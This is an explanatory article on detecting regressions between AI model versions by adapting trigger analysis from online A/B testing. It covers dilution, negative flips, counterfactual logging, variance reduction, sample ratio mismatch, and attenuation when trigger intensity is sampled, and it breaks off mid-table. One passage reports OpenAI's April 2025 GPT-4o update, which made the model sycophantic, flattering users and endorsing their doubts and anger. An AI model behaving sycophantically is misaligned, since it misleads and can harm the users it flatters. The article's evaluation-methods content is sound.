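# Estimating regressions between AI model versions by sampling the inputs on which they differ

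## Why can an average hide a change that affects few inputs?

In software engineering, a regression is a loss of performance that comes with an update. Developers update AI models often, and a new version usually does better on average than the one it replaces, but it can still fail on inputs that the old version handled well. If those inputs are a small share of the total, the failures barely change the average, and a developer who looks only at the average may release the new version without noticing them.

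Many changes to a large website reach only a few of its visitors, and the companies that run these sites have long had to measure their effects. Their analysts use trigger analysis, a method that grew out of A/B tests. They look only at the cases in which a change could have made a difference, estimate its effect there, and scale the estimate back to all cases.

### How an A/B test measures an effect

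An A/B test is a randomised experiment on the users of a website or app. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) describes the usual set-up. A company randomly assigns each user to a control group, which gets the existing product, or a treatment group, which gets the changed one. Each user stays in the same group on later visits. The company records an outcome for every user, such as revenue or clicks. The estimated treatment effect is the mean outcome in the treatment group minus the mean in the control group.

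The random split matters because users who differ in their experience of a product usually differ in other ways too. Kohavi and Longbotham give the example of Microsoft Office 365, where users who see more error messages are less likely to cancel their subscriptions, because heavy users run into more errors and also cancel less. A random split puts about the same mix of heavy and light users into both groups, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the change itself.

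Comparing groups is a way around a limit on what anyone can observe about a single user. Each user has two potential outcomes, one under the treatment and one under the control, and the effect on that user is the difference between them. A user who gets the treatment never shows the outcome under the control. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. One of Holland's examples is a fourth-grade pupil who can spend the year on a new arithmetic programme or on the standard one, and whose test score at the end reflects whichever programme it was. The statistical solution is to give up on the individual and estimate an average. If Y_t stands for the outcome under treatment and Y_c for the outcome under control, then

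average of (Y_t − Y_c) = average of Y_t − average of Y_c

and the two averages on the right can come from different people. The treatment group supplies one and the control group supplies the other.

Both averages come from a limited number of people, so the estimate would vary somewhat if the company repeated the experiment with other users. The standard error measures this variation as the standard deviation of the estimate over many imagined repetitions. With n users in each group and an outcome whose standard deviation is σ, the standard error of the difference is σ × √(2/n). Analysts usually report a 95% confidence interval, which runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above it. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many users.

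### Triggered inputs and dilution

Suppose engineers at a search engine redesign the weather forecast box above the results. A search for tomorrow's rain then shows different pages to the treatment and control groups, while a search for a train timetable shows both groups the same page. The weather search is a triggered input, meaning that the two variants behave differently on it. The trigger rate is the share of inputs that are triggered.

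*Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) describes many features at Microsoft that matter to few searches, such as a better weather result. Some of these features triggered on less than 0.1% of traffic. On Bing, Microsoft's search engine, the overall effect of a feature with low coverage was typically smaller than 0.1%. Deng and Hu required any team whose feature reached less than 20% of traffic to supply a trigger analysis as well as the ordinary one.

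The overall effects are so small because they are averages that include people who never encounter the change, for whom its effect is zero. This is called dilution. *Reduce Dilution and Improve Sensitivity with Trigger Analysis*, which Schultzberg and Ankargren wrote for Spotify's experimentation platform, gives a simple example. A change raises the outcome by an average of 2 units among the 10% of users who experience it, so the average effect over all users is 10% of 2 units, or 0.2 units. The overall effect equals the trigger rate (the share of users who experience the change) times the triggered effect (the average effect on those users), provided that the change doesn't affect anyone else.

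Dilution makes an effect harder to detect because it shrinks the effect more than the standard error. The unaffected 90% of users still differ in how much they listen or spend, and that variation stays in the average. Detecting an effect one tenth as large against the same variation takes a hundred times as many users.

The same arithmetic applies to AI models, with failures as the outcome. Suppose a new version behaves differently from the old one on 1 input in 500, a trigger rate of 0.2%, and the failure rate on those inputs rises by 20 percentage points, say from 5% to 25%. That is a serious regression for anyone who sends such inputs, but the failure rate over all inputs rises by 0.2% of 20 points, which is 0.04 points. A million requests would produce 400 additional failures, all among the 2,000 requests on which the versions behave differently.

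An ordinary A/B test would be very unlikely to detect this rise. Suppose the old version also fails on 5% of all inputs, and the developer sends 10,000 requests to each version and grades every answer. The standard error of the difference in failure rates is then about 0.31 points, almost eight times the size of the rise. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the conventional 5% significance level, the developer would need about 4.7 million graded answers from each version.

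Faults that affect a small share of requests occur in practice and can be hard to notice. In August 2025 a routing error sent some requests for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* puts the initial share at 0.8% of the model's requests. The first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and the company's evaluations missed the problem. An unrelated change later increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. This is only an analogy for a new model version, because the fault was in the servers and the model had not changed. The small share of affected requests is also probably not the only reason the evaluations missed the fault. Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which would have hidden some of the damage from the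 scores however many requests the company tested.

### What a new model version changes

A language model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers set during training. A version is one fixed set of weights together with its configuration. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company never changes the weights or configuration behind an existing model name and gives each updated version a new name. Other names are pointers that can be redirected to a different version. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) recorded that the name `chat-latest` now pointed to a new snapshot, so programs using that name began to receive answers from a different model with no change to their own code.

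OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Each update involved new post-training, in which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text. They first train the model on examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Engineers tested many small adjustments to this process separately and then combined them into a single model.

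The engineers who built the new weather box wrote the rule that decides when it appears, so they can use it to list the searches that trigger the box. Nobody writes such a rule for a model update. Training adjusts the weights that produce every answer, so a change made for one purpose can alter answers to unrelated questions. Someone has to run both versions and compare their answers to find out where they differ.

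Trigger analysis can improve the choice of inputs on which an outcome is measured, but it cannot reveal a failure that the outcome does not count as one. An update that OpenAI released in April 2025 is an example. It made GPT-4o sycophantic, so that the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users, and aggregate measures such as thumbs-up ratings were favourable. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. Dilution does not seem to have been the main problem. Users tended to like agreeable answers, and OpenAI concluded that its tests lacked the right signals for this behaviour.

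### Negative flips and positive flips

Dilution is one way for an average to hide a regression. Improvements elsewhere can also cancel it out. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced terms for this in a study of image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. A negative flip is an input that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. With both counted as shares of all inputs,

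new failure rate − old failure rate = negative flips − positive flips

If 3% of all inputs go from passing to failing and 5% go from failing to passing, the failure rate falls by 2 percentage points. The new version is better on average, even though it is worse on 3 of every 100 inputs.

Flips occur even when nobody has tried to change the model. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both reached 78.3% accuracy but disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those disagreements were negative flips, as Yan and colleagues assume, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images without changing the accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 produced negative flips on about 3% of the images.

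Language models can also improve on average while getting some inputs wrong that they used to get right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied an update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, two open models, that raised average accuracy by 4 points. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the old version chose the correct option, the blue whale, but the new one chose the howler monkey. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models judge how relevant a text is to a search query. With one of their two prompts, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human judges more often than version 3.1 did, but got 5.7% of the older version's correct judgements wrong.

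Looking only at triggered inputs removes dilution but not cancellation. The triggered effect is still an average, so fifty positive flips would cancel out fifty negative ones. A developer who cares about particular failures therefore has to count the negative flips separately, as well as measure the net change.

### The proposal

For a website, an analyst can sometimes determine for every case whether the two variants would have differed. Schultzberg and Ankargren describe doing this for a search service by sending each query to both the control and the treatment model and keeping the measurement only if the responses differ. This requires running both models on all the traffic. To avoid the work of finding every triggered case, meaning every case where the variants differ, *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) proposes checking only a random sample of cases.

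Carried over to AI models, the proposal has four steps.

1. Draw a random sample of inputs from the ones that users actually send.
2. Run both versions on each sampled input and apply a trigger check, a procedure that decides whether the two answers differ.
3. Grade both answers on the triggered inputs only, and subtract the old version's failure rate from the new version's.
4. Multiply this triggered effect by the share of the sample that was triggered. The product is an estimate of the overall effect.

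In the earlier example, a sample of 50,000 inputs would contain about 100 triggered ones. If the old version fails on 5 of these and the new version on 25, the triggered effect is 20 points. The trigger rate is 100 in 50,000, or 0.2%, so the estimated overall effect is 0.04 points. The developer grades 200 answers instead of the 100,000 required to grade both answers to every sampled input. The developer can also check each of the 100 inputs to see what kind of request now goes wrong, which a difference between two averages would not show.

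For the estimate to be right, the developer needs a valid definition of "different", a check that applies it accurately, and enough triggered inputs in the sample.

It is easy to define a triggered input for the weather box, because the page either changes or it does not. But two versions of a language model will often word the same answer differently. If every change of wording counts, nearly every input is triggered, and the developer again has to grade nearly everything. A definition that is too narrow does more harm, because it leaves out inputs on which failures have changed, and the multiplication in the last step silently sets the change on those inputs to zero.

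The check's accuracy matters more as triggered inputs become rarer, because almost every input it examines is then untriggered. If the check wrongly flags just 1% of the 49,900 untriggered inputs in the sample of 50,000, it produces 499 false alarms alongside the 100 real cases, and the share of inputs flagged is about six times the true trigger rate. Whether this ruins the final estimate depends on what the developer does with the false alarms. Missed triggered inputs are harder to correct for, because nobody grades them.

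The number of triggered inputs in a sample depends on chance as well as sample size. If 1 in 500 inputs is triggered, a random sample of 1,000 contains two on average, but about one such sample in seven contains none. From such a sample, the developer would see no difference between the versions.

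## How does an A/B test recover a diluted effect?

Trigger analysis needs a record, for every user or request in both groups, of whether the two variants would have behaved differently. This record is hard to produce because it depends on what a user would have seen in the other group. Once a company has it, the overall effect is Δ = p × δ, as described earlier, where p is the trigger rate and δ is the triggered effect.

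### Recording what the other variant would have done

When Microsoft first tested the weather box on Bing, a comparison of all users found no significant change, because few of them had searched for the weather. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes how the company identified those who had. In the treatment group, the logs showed who had received the box. Nobody in the control group received it, so Bing checked whether each control user's request would have produced the box under the treatment, and marked the log entry if so. This practice, called counterfactual logging, lets an analyst compare weather searchers who saw the box with those who did not.

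Running both systems on every request takes computing power and can slow the page down. Microsoft suggests doing the extra computation where the user doesn't have to wait for it, running only the component under test, or using a rule that needs less computation but marks too many requests. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* proposes checking only a random sample. Marking too many requests is fairly harmless in an A/B test, because the surplus requests are unaffected and fall into both groups alike. They lower δ and raise p in the same proportion, so the product of the two stays right on average and the analyst loses only some precision.

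The analyst must also decide how much of a user's behaviour to keep. Suppose someone types "sttle" into a search engine, clicks on the suggested spelling and finds what they want on the next page. The benefit appears on a different search from the one that showed the suggestion. Deng and Hu therefore keep whole sessions, meaning runs of consecutive searches by one user. In a session-trigger analysis, they include every session with at least one triggered search. In a user-trigger analysis, they include everything a user does from the first triggered session onwards, because a good feature may bring people back for searches that do not involve it. Session-trigger analysis is more precise, but it assumes that the effect ends with the session.

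An experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair shows how much the choice of population can matter. Wayfair's *When Assigned Isn't Exposed* describes how the company added AI-written summaries of customer reviews to its product pages. With about 4.2 million customers in each group, the add-to-cart rate changed by −0.01%, which was not statistically significant. But the summaries were far down the page, and only about 34% of customers scrolled that far. Both versions of the page had a reviews section, so Wayfair could identify the customers in each group who reached it. Among these 1.4 million customers per group, the add-to-cart rate was 0.20% higher with the summaries, a statistically significant difference.

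### How much precision the method gains

Suppose each group has n users and the outcome has standard deviation σ. The variance of an estimate is the square of its standard error, so for the ordinary comparison of all users it is 2σ²/n. A trigger analysis has only pn users in each group, which makes the variance of the triggered effect larger, at 2σ²/(pn). Multiplying an estimate by p multiplies its variance by p², and so

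variance of (p × δ) = p² × 2σ²/(pn) = p × 2σ²/n

The estimate of the overall effect has p times the variance of the ordinary estimate, where p is the trigger rate. At a trigger rate of 5%, the variance falls 20-fold, the figure given in *Zero to Hero*, an Airbnb paper by Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021). The standard error falls by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20.

At a trigger rate of 10%, then, trigger analysis cuts the number of users an experiment needs by a factor of ten. An effect diluted to a tenth of its size takes a hundred times as many users to detect, so comparing only triggered users requires a hundredth as many people, but the company has to enrol ten users to find each of them.

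The derivation assumes that the outcome varies as much among triggered users as among all users. It also ignores the uncertainty in p, which is usually small. If the standard deviation among triggered users is σ_t, the variance falls by a factor of σ²/(p × σ_t²). In *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, a study of A/B tests at LinkedIn, Chen, Liu and Xu (2018) expect triggered users to be more alike than users overall, since they all met the same condition. If they are, the variance falls by a factor larger than 1/p.

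The reduction can also be smaller than the rule predicts. In the earlier example, a model update affects 0.2% of inputs and raises the failure rate on them from 5% to 25%. The rule predicts a 500-fold reduction, but the actual reduction is about 200-fold, because an outcome that occurs 25% of the time varies more than one that occurs 5% of the time. Deng and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations of an experiment with 100,000 users and a 5% trigger rate. Trigger analysis cut the standard error from 0.0122 to 0.00315, a 15-fold reduction in variance.

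### Where the simple formula fails

Deng and Hu proved that Δ = p × δ holds for what they call additive metrics, such as the number of searches a user makes. An additive outcome is the sum of a part that comes from triggered activity and a part that comes from everything else. To find the overall effect, add up every user's outcome under the treatment, subtract the total under the control, and divide by the number of users N. Users who never trigger contribute nothing to the difference. For the N_t users who do trigger, the part from untriggered activity cancels out as well. What remains is the total effect on triggered activity, and

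Δ = (total effect on triggered activity) / N = (N_t / N) × (total effect on triggered activity) / N_t = p × δ

Many important search engine metrics are not additive. One is the session success rate per user, which is the share of each user's sessions that end successfully, averaged over users so that a few heavy users don't dominate. The effect on such a rate depends on how many of a user's sessions are triggered, so analysts often multiply the triggered effect by the average share of sessions that are triggered. Deng and Hu use an example of two users and a feature that helps them find a result faster to show that this estimate can be badly wrong.

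| | Sessions | Triggered sessions | Time saved in the triggered session | Average saving per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 2 | 1 | 100 ms | 50 ms |
| User 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 ms | 2 ms |

The true average saving is the mean of 50 and 2 milliseconds, or 26 milliseconds. The common formula multiplies the mean saving in triggered sessions, 60 milliseconds, by the average share of sessions triggered, which is 30% (the mean of 50% and 10%). This gives 18 milliseconds, almost a third too low.

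The formula fails because the user who gains most from the feature also triggers it in a larger share of sessions. Averaging the savings and the shares separately ignores this correlation. The formula would be right on average if the two were uncorrelated, but Deng and Hu argue that correlation is very common, since heavy and light users often differ in both. In some real experiments, the formula's estimate fell outside the 95% confidence interval from the ordinary comparison of all users.

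The remedy is to scale each user's result by that user's trigger rate before averaging. Multiplying 100 by 50% and 20 by 10% gives 50 and 2, and their mean is the correct 26. An analyst can't observe a single user's saving, because that would require both potential outcomes. But the analyst can multiply each user's outcome in triggered sessions by that user's trigger rate, then compare the means of these products in the two groups. Deng and Hu call this the exact formula. It holds only if the treatment doesn't change the number of sessions.

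For AI models, the simple formula is enough if the outcome is the share of inputs on which a version fails, because each input counts once. A developer who instead averaged the failure rates of individual users would have the same problem as the search engine.

Schultzberg and Ankargren warn that a 10% improvement among triggered users does not mean a 10% improvement overall, and that some metrics are notoriously difficult to translate back to the whole population. They recommend using trigger analysis mainly as strong evidence of a change's direction, not as a precise estimate of its size.

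### Using untriggered data as a correction

Deng and Hu also found a way to avoid choosing between formulas. Suppose the treatment group in a Bing experiment does better than the control group on searches the new feature could not have affected. The treatment group must then, by chance, contain users who find things more easily. Those users probably also do better on the triggered searches, and the analyst can correct for this.

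Let Δ(X) be the difference between the groups in the outcome of interest, and Δ(Y) the difference in the same outcome calculated from untriggered activity only. The corrected estimate is

Δ* = Δ(X) − θ × Δ(Y)

Since the treatment has no effect on Y, Δ(Y) is zero on average, and the correction introduces no bias for any value of θ. The analyst chooses the θ that minimizes the variance, which is the covariance of Δ(X) and Δ(Y) divided by the variance of Δ(Y). This choice multiplies the original variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. A variable used this way is called a covariate. The method extends CUPED, a common A/B testing technique that uses each user's behaviour before the experiment as the covariate.

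For an additive outcome, the simple dilution formula is the special case where θ is 1, which subtracts all the untriggered activity and leaves only the triggered part. A different θ can do better because it also uses the correlation between a user's triggered and untriggered behaviour.

Deng and Hu tried these methods on three Bing experiments, each with 28 to 40 million users. The outcome was each user's session success rate. The covariates were each user's trigger rate and their success rate in untriggered sessions. The table gives the change in variance relative to the ordinary comparison of all users, so a negative number is an improvement.

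| What the experiment changed | Users triggered | Sessions triggered | Exact formula, user-trigger | Exact formula, session-trigger | Covariates, user-trigger | Covariates, session-trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of related searches | 5% | 1% | −89% | −97% | −96% | −98% |
| Video answers | 33% | 21% | +17% | −28% | −79% | −86% |
| Size of results | 65% | 60% | +49% | +31% | −36% | −54% |

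The covariate method reduced variance in all three experiments. In the user-trigger analyses, the reductions were at least as large as the 95%, 67% and 35% expected from the 1/p rule. The exact formula worked well when few users triggered, but in three of the six analyses it gave a less precise estimate than ignoring triggers.

The exact formula did badly because multiplying by each user's trigger rate adds variation. If two users both succeed in 80% of their triggered sessions, but one triggers in 20% of sessions and the other in all of them, the formula assigns them 16% and 80%. At low trigger rates, this added variation is small compared with the noise the formula removes. When many users trigger, but at very different rates, the added variation can be larger than the noise removed.

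Combining the two methods reduced variance the most. With the exact formula's outcome and the same covariates, the session-trigger variance fell by 99%, 90% and 69%. Deng and Hu still recommend the plain covariate method for general use because it works even if the treatment changes the number of sessions.

### When the control group's triggers are invisible

Counterfactual logging is impossible for some treatments. Suppose a company invites half of its users to switch on a new feature. It can see who accepts, but it can't tell which users in the control group would have accepted, because they were never invited. This is called one-sided triggering. Comparing the people who accepted with the whole control group would be misleading, because people who try new features are probably more active to begin with.

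Deng and colleagues instead use the treatment users who did not accept. They assume that the feature has no effect on these users, who can then serve the same purpose as the untriggered searches at Bing. The method also needs a comparable set of users from the control group, which it constructs by weighting.

1. Fit a model to the treatment group that predicts, from data recorded before the experiment, how likely each user is to accept.
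2. Apply the model to the control group and give each user a weight equal to the predicted probability of not accepting. The weighted control group should then resemble the treatment users who did not accept.
3. Subtract the weighted mean outcome of the control group from the mean outcome of those treatment users. Neither set of people used the feature, so this difference should be zero on average.
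4. Use the difference to correct the ordinary estimate, in the same way as Δ(Y) above.

The weights work if, among control users with the same recorded characteristics, those who would have accepted have the same average outcome as those who would not. This assumption is called weak principal ignorability. Analysts can't check it directly because they never observe what control users would have done, but they can check whether the difference in step 3 is close to zero, as the assumption implies it should be.

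Deng and colleagues applied the method to an experiment that counted conversions among 2.5 million users. In the treatment group, 5% switched on the feature. An ordinary adjustment for 31 characteristics recorded before the experiment reduced the variance 8.5-fold. Adding the weighted correction brought the reduction to 125-fold, but the difference in step 3 was far from zero (p = 10⁻³⁴). Users who switched on the feature evidently differed from the others in ways that the 31 characteristics did not capture.

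The researchers then added two measures of how active each user was during the experiment. Analysts normally avoid such data because the treatment may have influenced it, but it was safe to use here because neither set of users in the comparison had the feature. The new difference passed the test, with a p-value of 0.485, and the variance was still 59 times smaller than in the ordinary comparison. The trigger information accounted for about a factor of 7 of this reduction, and the ordinary adjustment accounted for the rest.

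The correction removes less chance variation the more closely an analyst matches the two sets of users on what happened during the experiment. If the analyst matched them on the outcome itself, the difference between them would always be zero and the correction would have no effect.

Passing the test is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss small biases, and they expect that analysts will often have to add variables and retest several times before they pass. Passing after repeated attempts offers less assurance than passing on the first. The bias need not be trivial, either. When the researchers left out a relevant characteristic in a simulation, the method's estimates averaged 0.0797 for a true effect of 0.0750, an error of more than two standard errors.

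### When the treatment changes who triggers

Random assignment makes the treatment and control groups comparable, but the triggered users in the two groups are comparable only if the treatment does not affect who triggers. Schultzberg and Ankargren give the example of a change to an item at the bottom of a web page, where the analyst counts only users who scroll down to it. If the new variant loads slightly more slowly, some impatient users will leave before reaching the item. The triggered users in the treatment group are then more patient, on average, than those in the control group, so their outcomes may differ even if the change itself has no effect.

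Lukas Vermeer's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to this problem, gives a real example of how much missing users can distort a result. A test meant to split users equally recorded 9,463 in the control group and 7,681 in the treatment group. The treatment page took about five seconds longer to load, which interfered with the tracking. Among recorded users, the treatment group converted at a slightly higher rate, 2.51% against 2.48%. If none of the roughly 1,800 missing users converted, the treatment group's true rate was 2.04%, which is 18% lower than the control group's.

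An imbalance of this kind is called a sample ratio mismatch, and analysts can detect it by counting. Suppose a company assigns users equally to the two groups and finds 10,300 triggered users in one and 9,700 in the other. With no influence on who triggers, it would expect 10,000 in each. The chi-squared statistic squares each gap between the observed and expected counts, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

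(10,300 − 10,000)² / 10,000 + (9,700 − 10,000)² / 10,000 = 9 + 9 = 18

Chance would produce a value this large in about 1 experiment in 45,000, so something is almost certainly wrong. The statistic depends on the sample size as well as the ratio. With 103 users against 97, it is 0.18, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about two times in three.

Companies that run hundreds of experiments at once also have to limit false alarms. According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, the company's platform raises an alert when the p-value is below 0.0005 (a statistic of about 12) and withholds an experiment's results from analysts until the experiment passes the check. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system at eBay. The original version produced a great many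 false alarms, and the company replaced it with sequential tests, which account for repeated checks of the counts as data come in.

Mismatches are common even at companies with long experience. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that about 10% of LinkedIn's triggered experiments used to have this bias. The rate at Microsoft was about 6% over roughly a year, according to a 2019 study that *Frequently Asked Questions* quotes, but that rate isn't directly comparable because it wasn't limited to triggered experiments. Schultzberg and Ankargren report that the most common source of mismatches at Spotify is poorly designed exposure filters, the conditions that determine which users an analysis includes.

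The missing users are often those the treatment affected most. Microsoft describes a test on its MSN site that increased the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16. Engagement appeared to fall because the larger display engaged some people so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them. Once the team corrected this, the result reversed. LinkedIn had a similar problem with a new model for recommending jobs to members who were not looking for one. The better recommendations led some of them to view more job pages, so another program classified them as active job seekers and dropped them from the experiment.

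To find the cause of a mismatch, an analyst can start by counting everyone assigned to each group. If those counts are balanced but the counts of triggered users are not, the trigger condition is probably the cause. Microsoft gives the example of a new field for coupon codes on a checkout page. A condition that selects users who saw the field will select only users in the treatment group, unless the company has added counterfactual logging to the control. Selecting everyone who visited the checkout page solves the problem, but it includes some people whom the field did not affect.

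Wong, Nettiksimmons and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation*, describe failures that can affect only one group. In their example, a shopping app must download a configuration file before showing a product video, and only treatment users need the file. An analyst who kept only the users for whom the treatment worked would compare people with good connections to everyone in the control group. Wong and colleagues recommend selecting users by an event that is the same in both groups, such as opening the product page, and checking the ratio of treatment to control users at each stage from assignment onwards.

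Balanced counts do not guarantee comparable groups. For example, a treatment that drives away 300 impatient users and attracts 300 enthusiastic ones leaves the totals unchanged. The test also can't detect a log that misses the same share of affected cases in both groups. This error matters a great deal when the cases are outputs of two AI models.

### Checking the untriggered cases

These methods all assume that the treatment has no effect on untriggered cases. An analyst can test this by comparing the untriggered cases in the two groups, which should have the same average outcome. A significant difference may mean that the effect has spread beyond the triggered cases, that the log has missed some of them, or that the groups were not comparable. It may also be due to chance, since about 1 in 20 such tests will find a difference at the usual significance level even when none exists.

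Deng and Hu ran this test on the untriggered sessions in their three Bing experiments and got p-values of 0.23, 0.38 and 0.55. They found no evidence of an effect, but they point out that such a result can never prove there was none. There is good reason to rule out an effect on users who never triggered the feature, because they saw the same pages they would have seen in the other group. It is harder to rule out an effect on an untriggered session if the user had met the feature earlier, because that experience may have changed how the person searches. Deng and Hu accepted the simpler explanation, that there was no effect, because they had no evidence against it.

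A null result is least reassuring when the trigger rate is low, which is also when trigger analysis is most useful. At a trigger rate of 5%, and with equal variances, the untriggered cases contribute 95% of the variance in the ordinary comparison. Trigger analysis is precise because it sets their contribution to zero instead of estimating it. Suppose it gives an overall effect of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.02, which looks very clear. The standard error of the untriggered cases' contribution is then about 0.087. Even if that contribution is estimated at zero, the data are compatible with anything from about −0.17 to +0.17, which is enough to reverse the sign of the overall effect. The test can reveal a large problem, but support for the assumption that untriggered cases contribute nothing has to come mainly from knowledge of how the product works.

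In Wayfair's experiment, an improvement of 0.20% among the 34% of customers who reached the summaries should appear as about 0.07% overall, which Wayfair considers close enough to the observed −0.01%. But if both groups of customers add items to their carts at similar rates, the figures imply that the rate among customers who never reached the summaries was about 0.12% lower in the treatment group. That difference could be chance, or the change could have affected people before they scrolled down. Wayfair routinely tests untriggered customers for an effect, but does not report the result or the standard errors for this experiment. When a change could plausibly affect customers before the trigger, such as a new component that slows the page down, Wayfair advises against trigger analysis and compares all customers instead.

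## Can a random sample replace checking every case?

A large online retailer can receive billions of page views a day, and counterfactual logging of every view can cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Tanmoy Das, Dohyeon Lee and Arnab Sinha of Amazon. Their paper, *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, proposes checking a small random sample of each product's page views instead.

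A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the trigger rate. But the method also uses the sampled data in a regression to estimate the overall effect, and sampling noise biases that estimate towards zero. The bias is small if the triggered views are concentrated in some products, but it can remove almost all of the estimated effect if they are spread thinly across all products.

### An experiment on product images

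In the paper's example, a retailer has several pictures of each product, and a ranking model chooses their order on the product's page. The order can change from one visit to the next. To test an updated model, the retailer randomly assigns products, rather than customers, to a control group that uses the old model's order or a treatment group that uses the new model's.

A view is triggered if the two models put the pictures in different orders. The retailer can check this while the page loads, or later if it has stored the original ranking.

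A product's trigger intensity, r, is the share of its views that are triggered. A product with a million views has a trigger intensity of 0.3 if the models disagree on 300,000 of them. The same method works for an experiment that randomises customers, where each customer has a trigger intensity.

### The regression on trigger intensity

Das, Lee and Sinha model the average outcome per view of each product, y, as

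y = β₀ + β₁ r + β₂ T r + noise

where T is 1 for treatment products and 0 for control products. The outcome could be purchases, for example. β₀ is the average outcome on untriggered views. β₁ allows for triggered views that differ from the others even under the old model, perhaps because products with many similar pictures sell differently. β₂ is the triggered effect, the change that the new model makes on a triggered view.

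The effect on a product is therefore β₂ r, and the overall effect is β₂ × E[r], where E[r] is the average trigger intensity across products. This is the dilution formula again, with E[r] as the trigger rate.

Das, Lee and Sinha's baseline is the ordinary comparison of the two groups, which ignores triggers. An analyst who has checked every view, which they call full knowledge, can estimate β₂ by least squares:

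estimate of β₂ = (average of y × r in treatment − average of y × r in control) / average of r²

Multiplying this by the average of r gives the overall effect. With partial knowledge, the analyst checks m randomly chosen views of each product and calculates r′, the share of those views that are triggered. The formula is the same, with r′ in place of r.

Full knowledge helps because it gives more weight to the products that the change affected most. Suppose someone picks a triggered view at random and looks up the trigger intensity of its product. If all products have the same number of views, the average answer is

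κ = E[r²] / E[r]

which measures how concentrated the triggered views are. Das, Lee and Sinha's formulas imply that full knowledge multiplies the variance of the baseline estimate by E[r]/κ, and by somewhat less if trigger intensity also explains some of the differences between products. If 0.1% of products trigger on every view and the rest never do, κ is 1 and the variance falls 1,000-fold, as the 1/p rule predicts. If every product triggers on 0.1% of its views, κ is 0.001 and the variance does not fall at all. Every product has then had the same amount of treatment, so the analyst has no reason to give some of them more weight.

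The first version of *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* describes a simulation in which full knowledge reduced the standard error by as much as 85%, or the variance by a factor of about 44.

The model assumes that the treatment has the same effect on every triggered view. If the effect varies with a product's trigger intensity, the estimate can be wrong even with full knowledge, much as Deng and Hu found for the common dilution formula. Suppose half of the products trigger on 10% of views and gain 3 units on each triggered view, while the other half trigger on 90% and gain 1 unit. The true overall effect is the average of 0.3 and 0.9, or 0.6 units. The regression gives 0.51 because it weights products by the square of their trigger intensity, so most of the weight falls on the products with the smaller gain.

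### Why a small sample shrinks the estimate

Suppose every product triggers on exactly 0.1% of its views, and the analyst checks 20 views of each. About 98% of the products will have no triggered views in the sample, so their estimated trigger intensity will be zero. Nearly all the others will have exactly one, so their estimate will be 5%, which is 50 times the true value.

All the products have then had the same amount of treatment, and the effect on each is 0.001 × β₂, but the regression compares products that appear to have had none with products that appear to have had a lot. Dividing the effect by the apparent trigger intensity of 0.05 gives a slope of 0.02 × β₂, which is 2% of the correct value. The average of r′ is still correct, at about 0.1%, so the estimate of the overall effect is also 2% of the true effect.

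Statisticians call this attenuation, and it affects any regression on a noisy measurement. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) gives the standard result. If the true predictor has variance σ_X² and the measurement adds independent noise with variance σ_U², the estimated slope is on average the true slope multiplied by

λ = σ_X² / (σ_X² + σ_U²)

In Das, Lee and Sinha's regression, the average of r² replaces the variance of r because the model has no separate term for the treatment, so the effect must be zero when r is zero.

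That requirement causes both the gain in precision and the bias. An analyst could add a separate treatment term and calculate the effect at the average value of r′. The estimate of the overall effect would then be essentially unbiased, however noisy r′ was, because a least-squares line always passes through the averages of the data. But most of the gain in precision would disappear, because the estimate would be the ordinary difference between the groups, adjusted only for chance differences in r′.

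### How much of the effect disappears

The amount of attenuation follows from the variance of a random sample. If a product's trigger intensity is r, the share of triggered views in a sample of m has variance r(1 − r)/m. Averaged over products, the noise is (E[r] − E[r²])/m. Das, Lee and Sinha use this to calculate the bias in absolute terms. Dividing their expression by the true effect, β₂ × E[r], which they do not do, gives the share of the effect that the estimate misses:

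share lost = (E[r] − E[r²]) / ((m − 1) E[r²] + E[r]) = (1 − κ) / (1 + (m − 1) κ)

For a given sample size, the share lost depends only on κ, not on the number of products, the noise in the outcome or the size of the effect. The table applies the formula to four triggering patterns. Its third column shows how much the analyst could reduce the variance by checking every view.

| Which views are triggered | κ | Variance reduction with full knowledge | Effect lost with 20 views per product | Views per product for a 10% loss |
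|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of every product's views | 0.3 | none | 10% | 21 |
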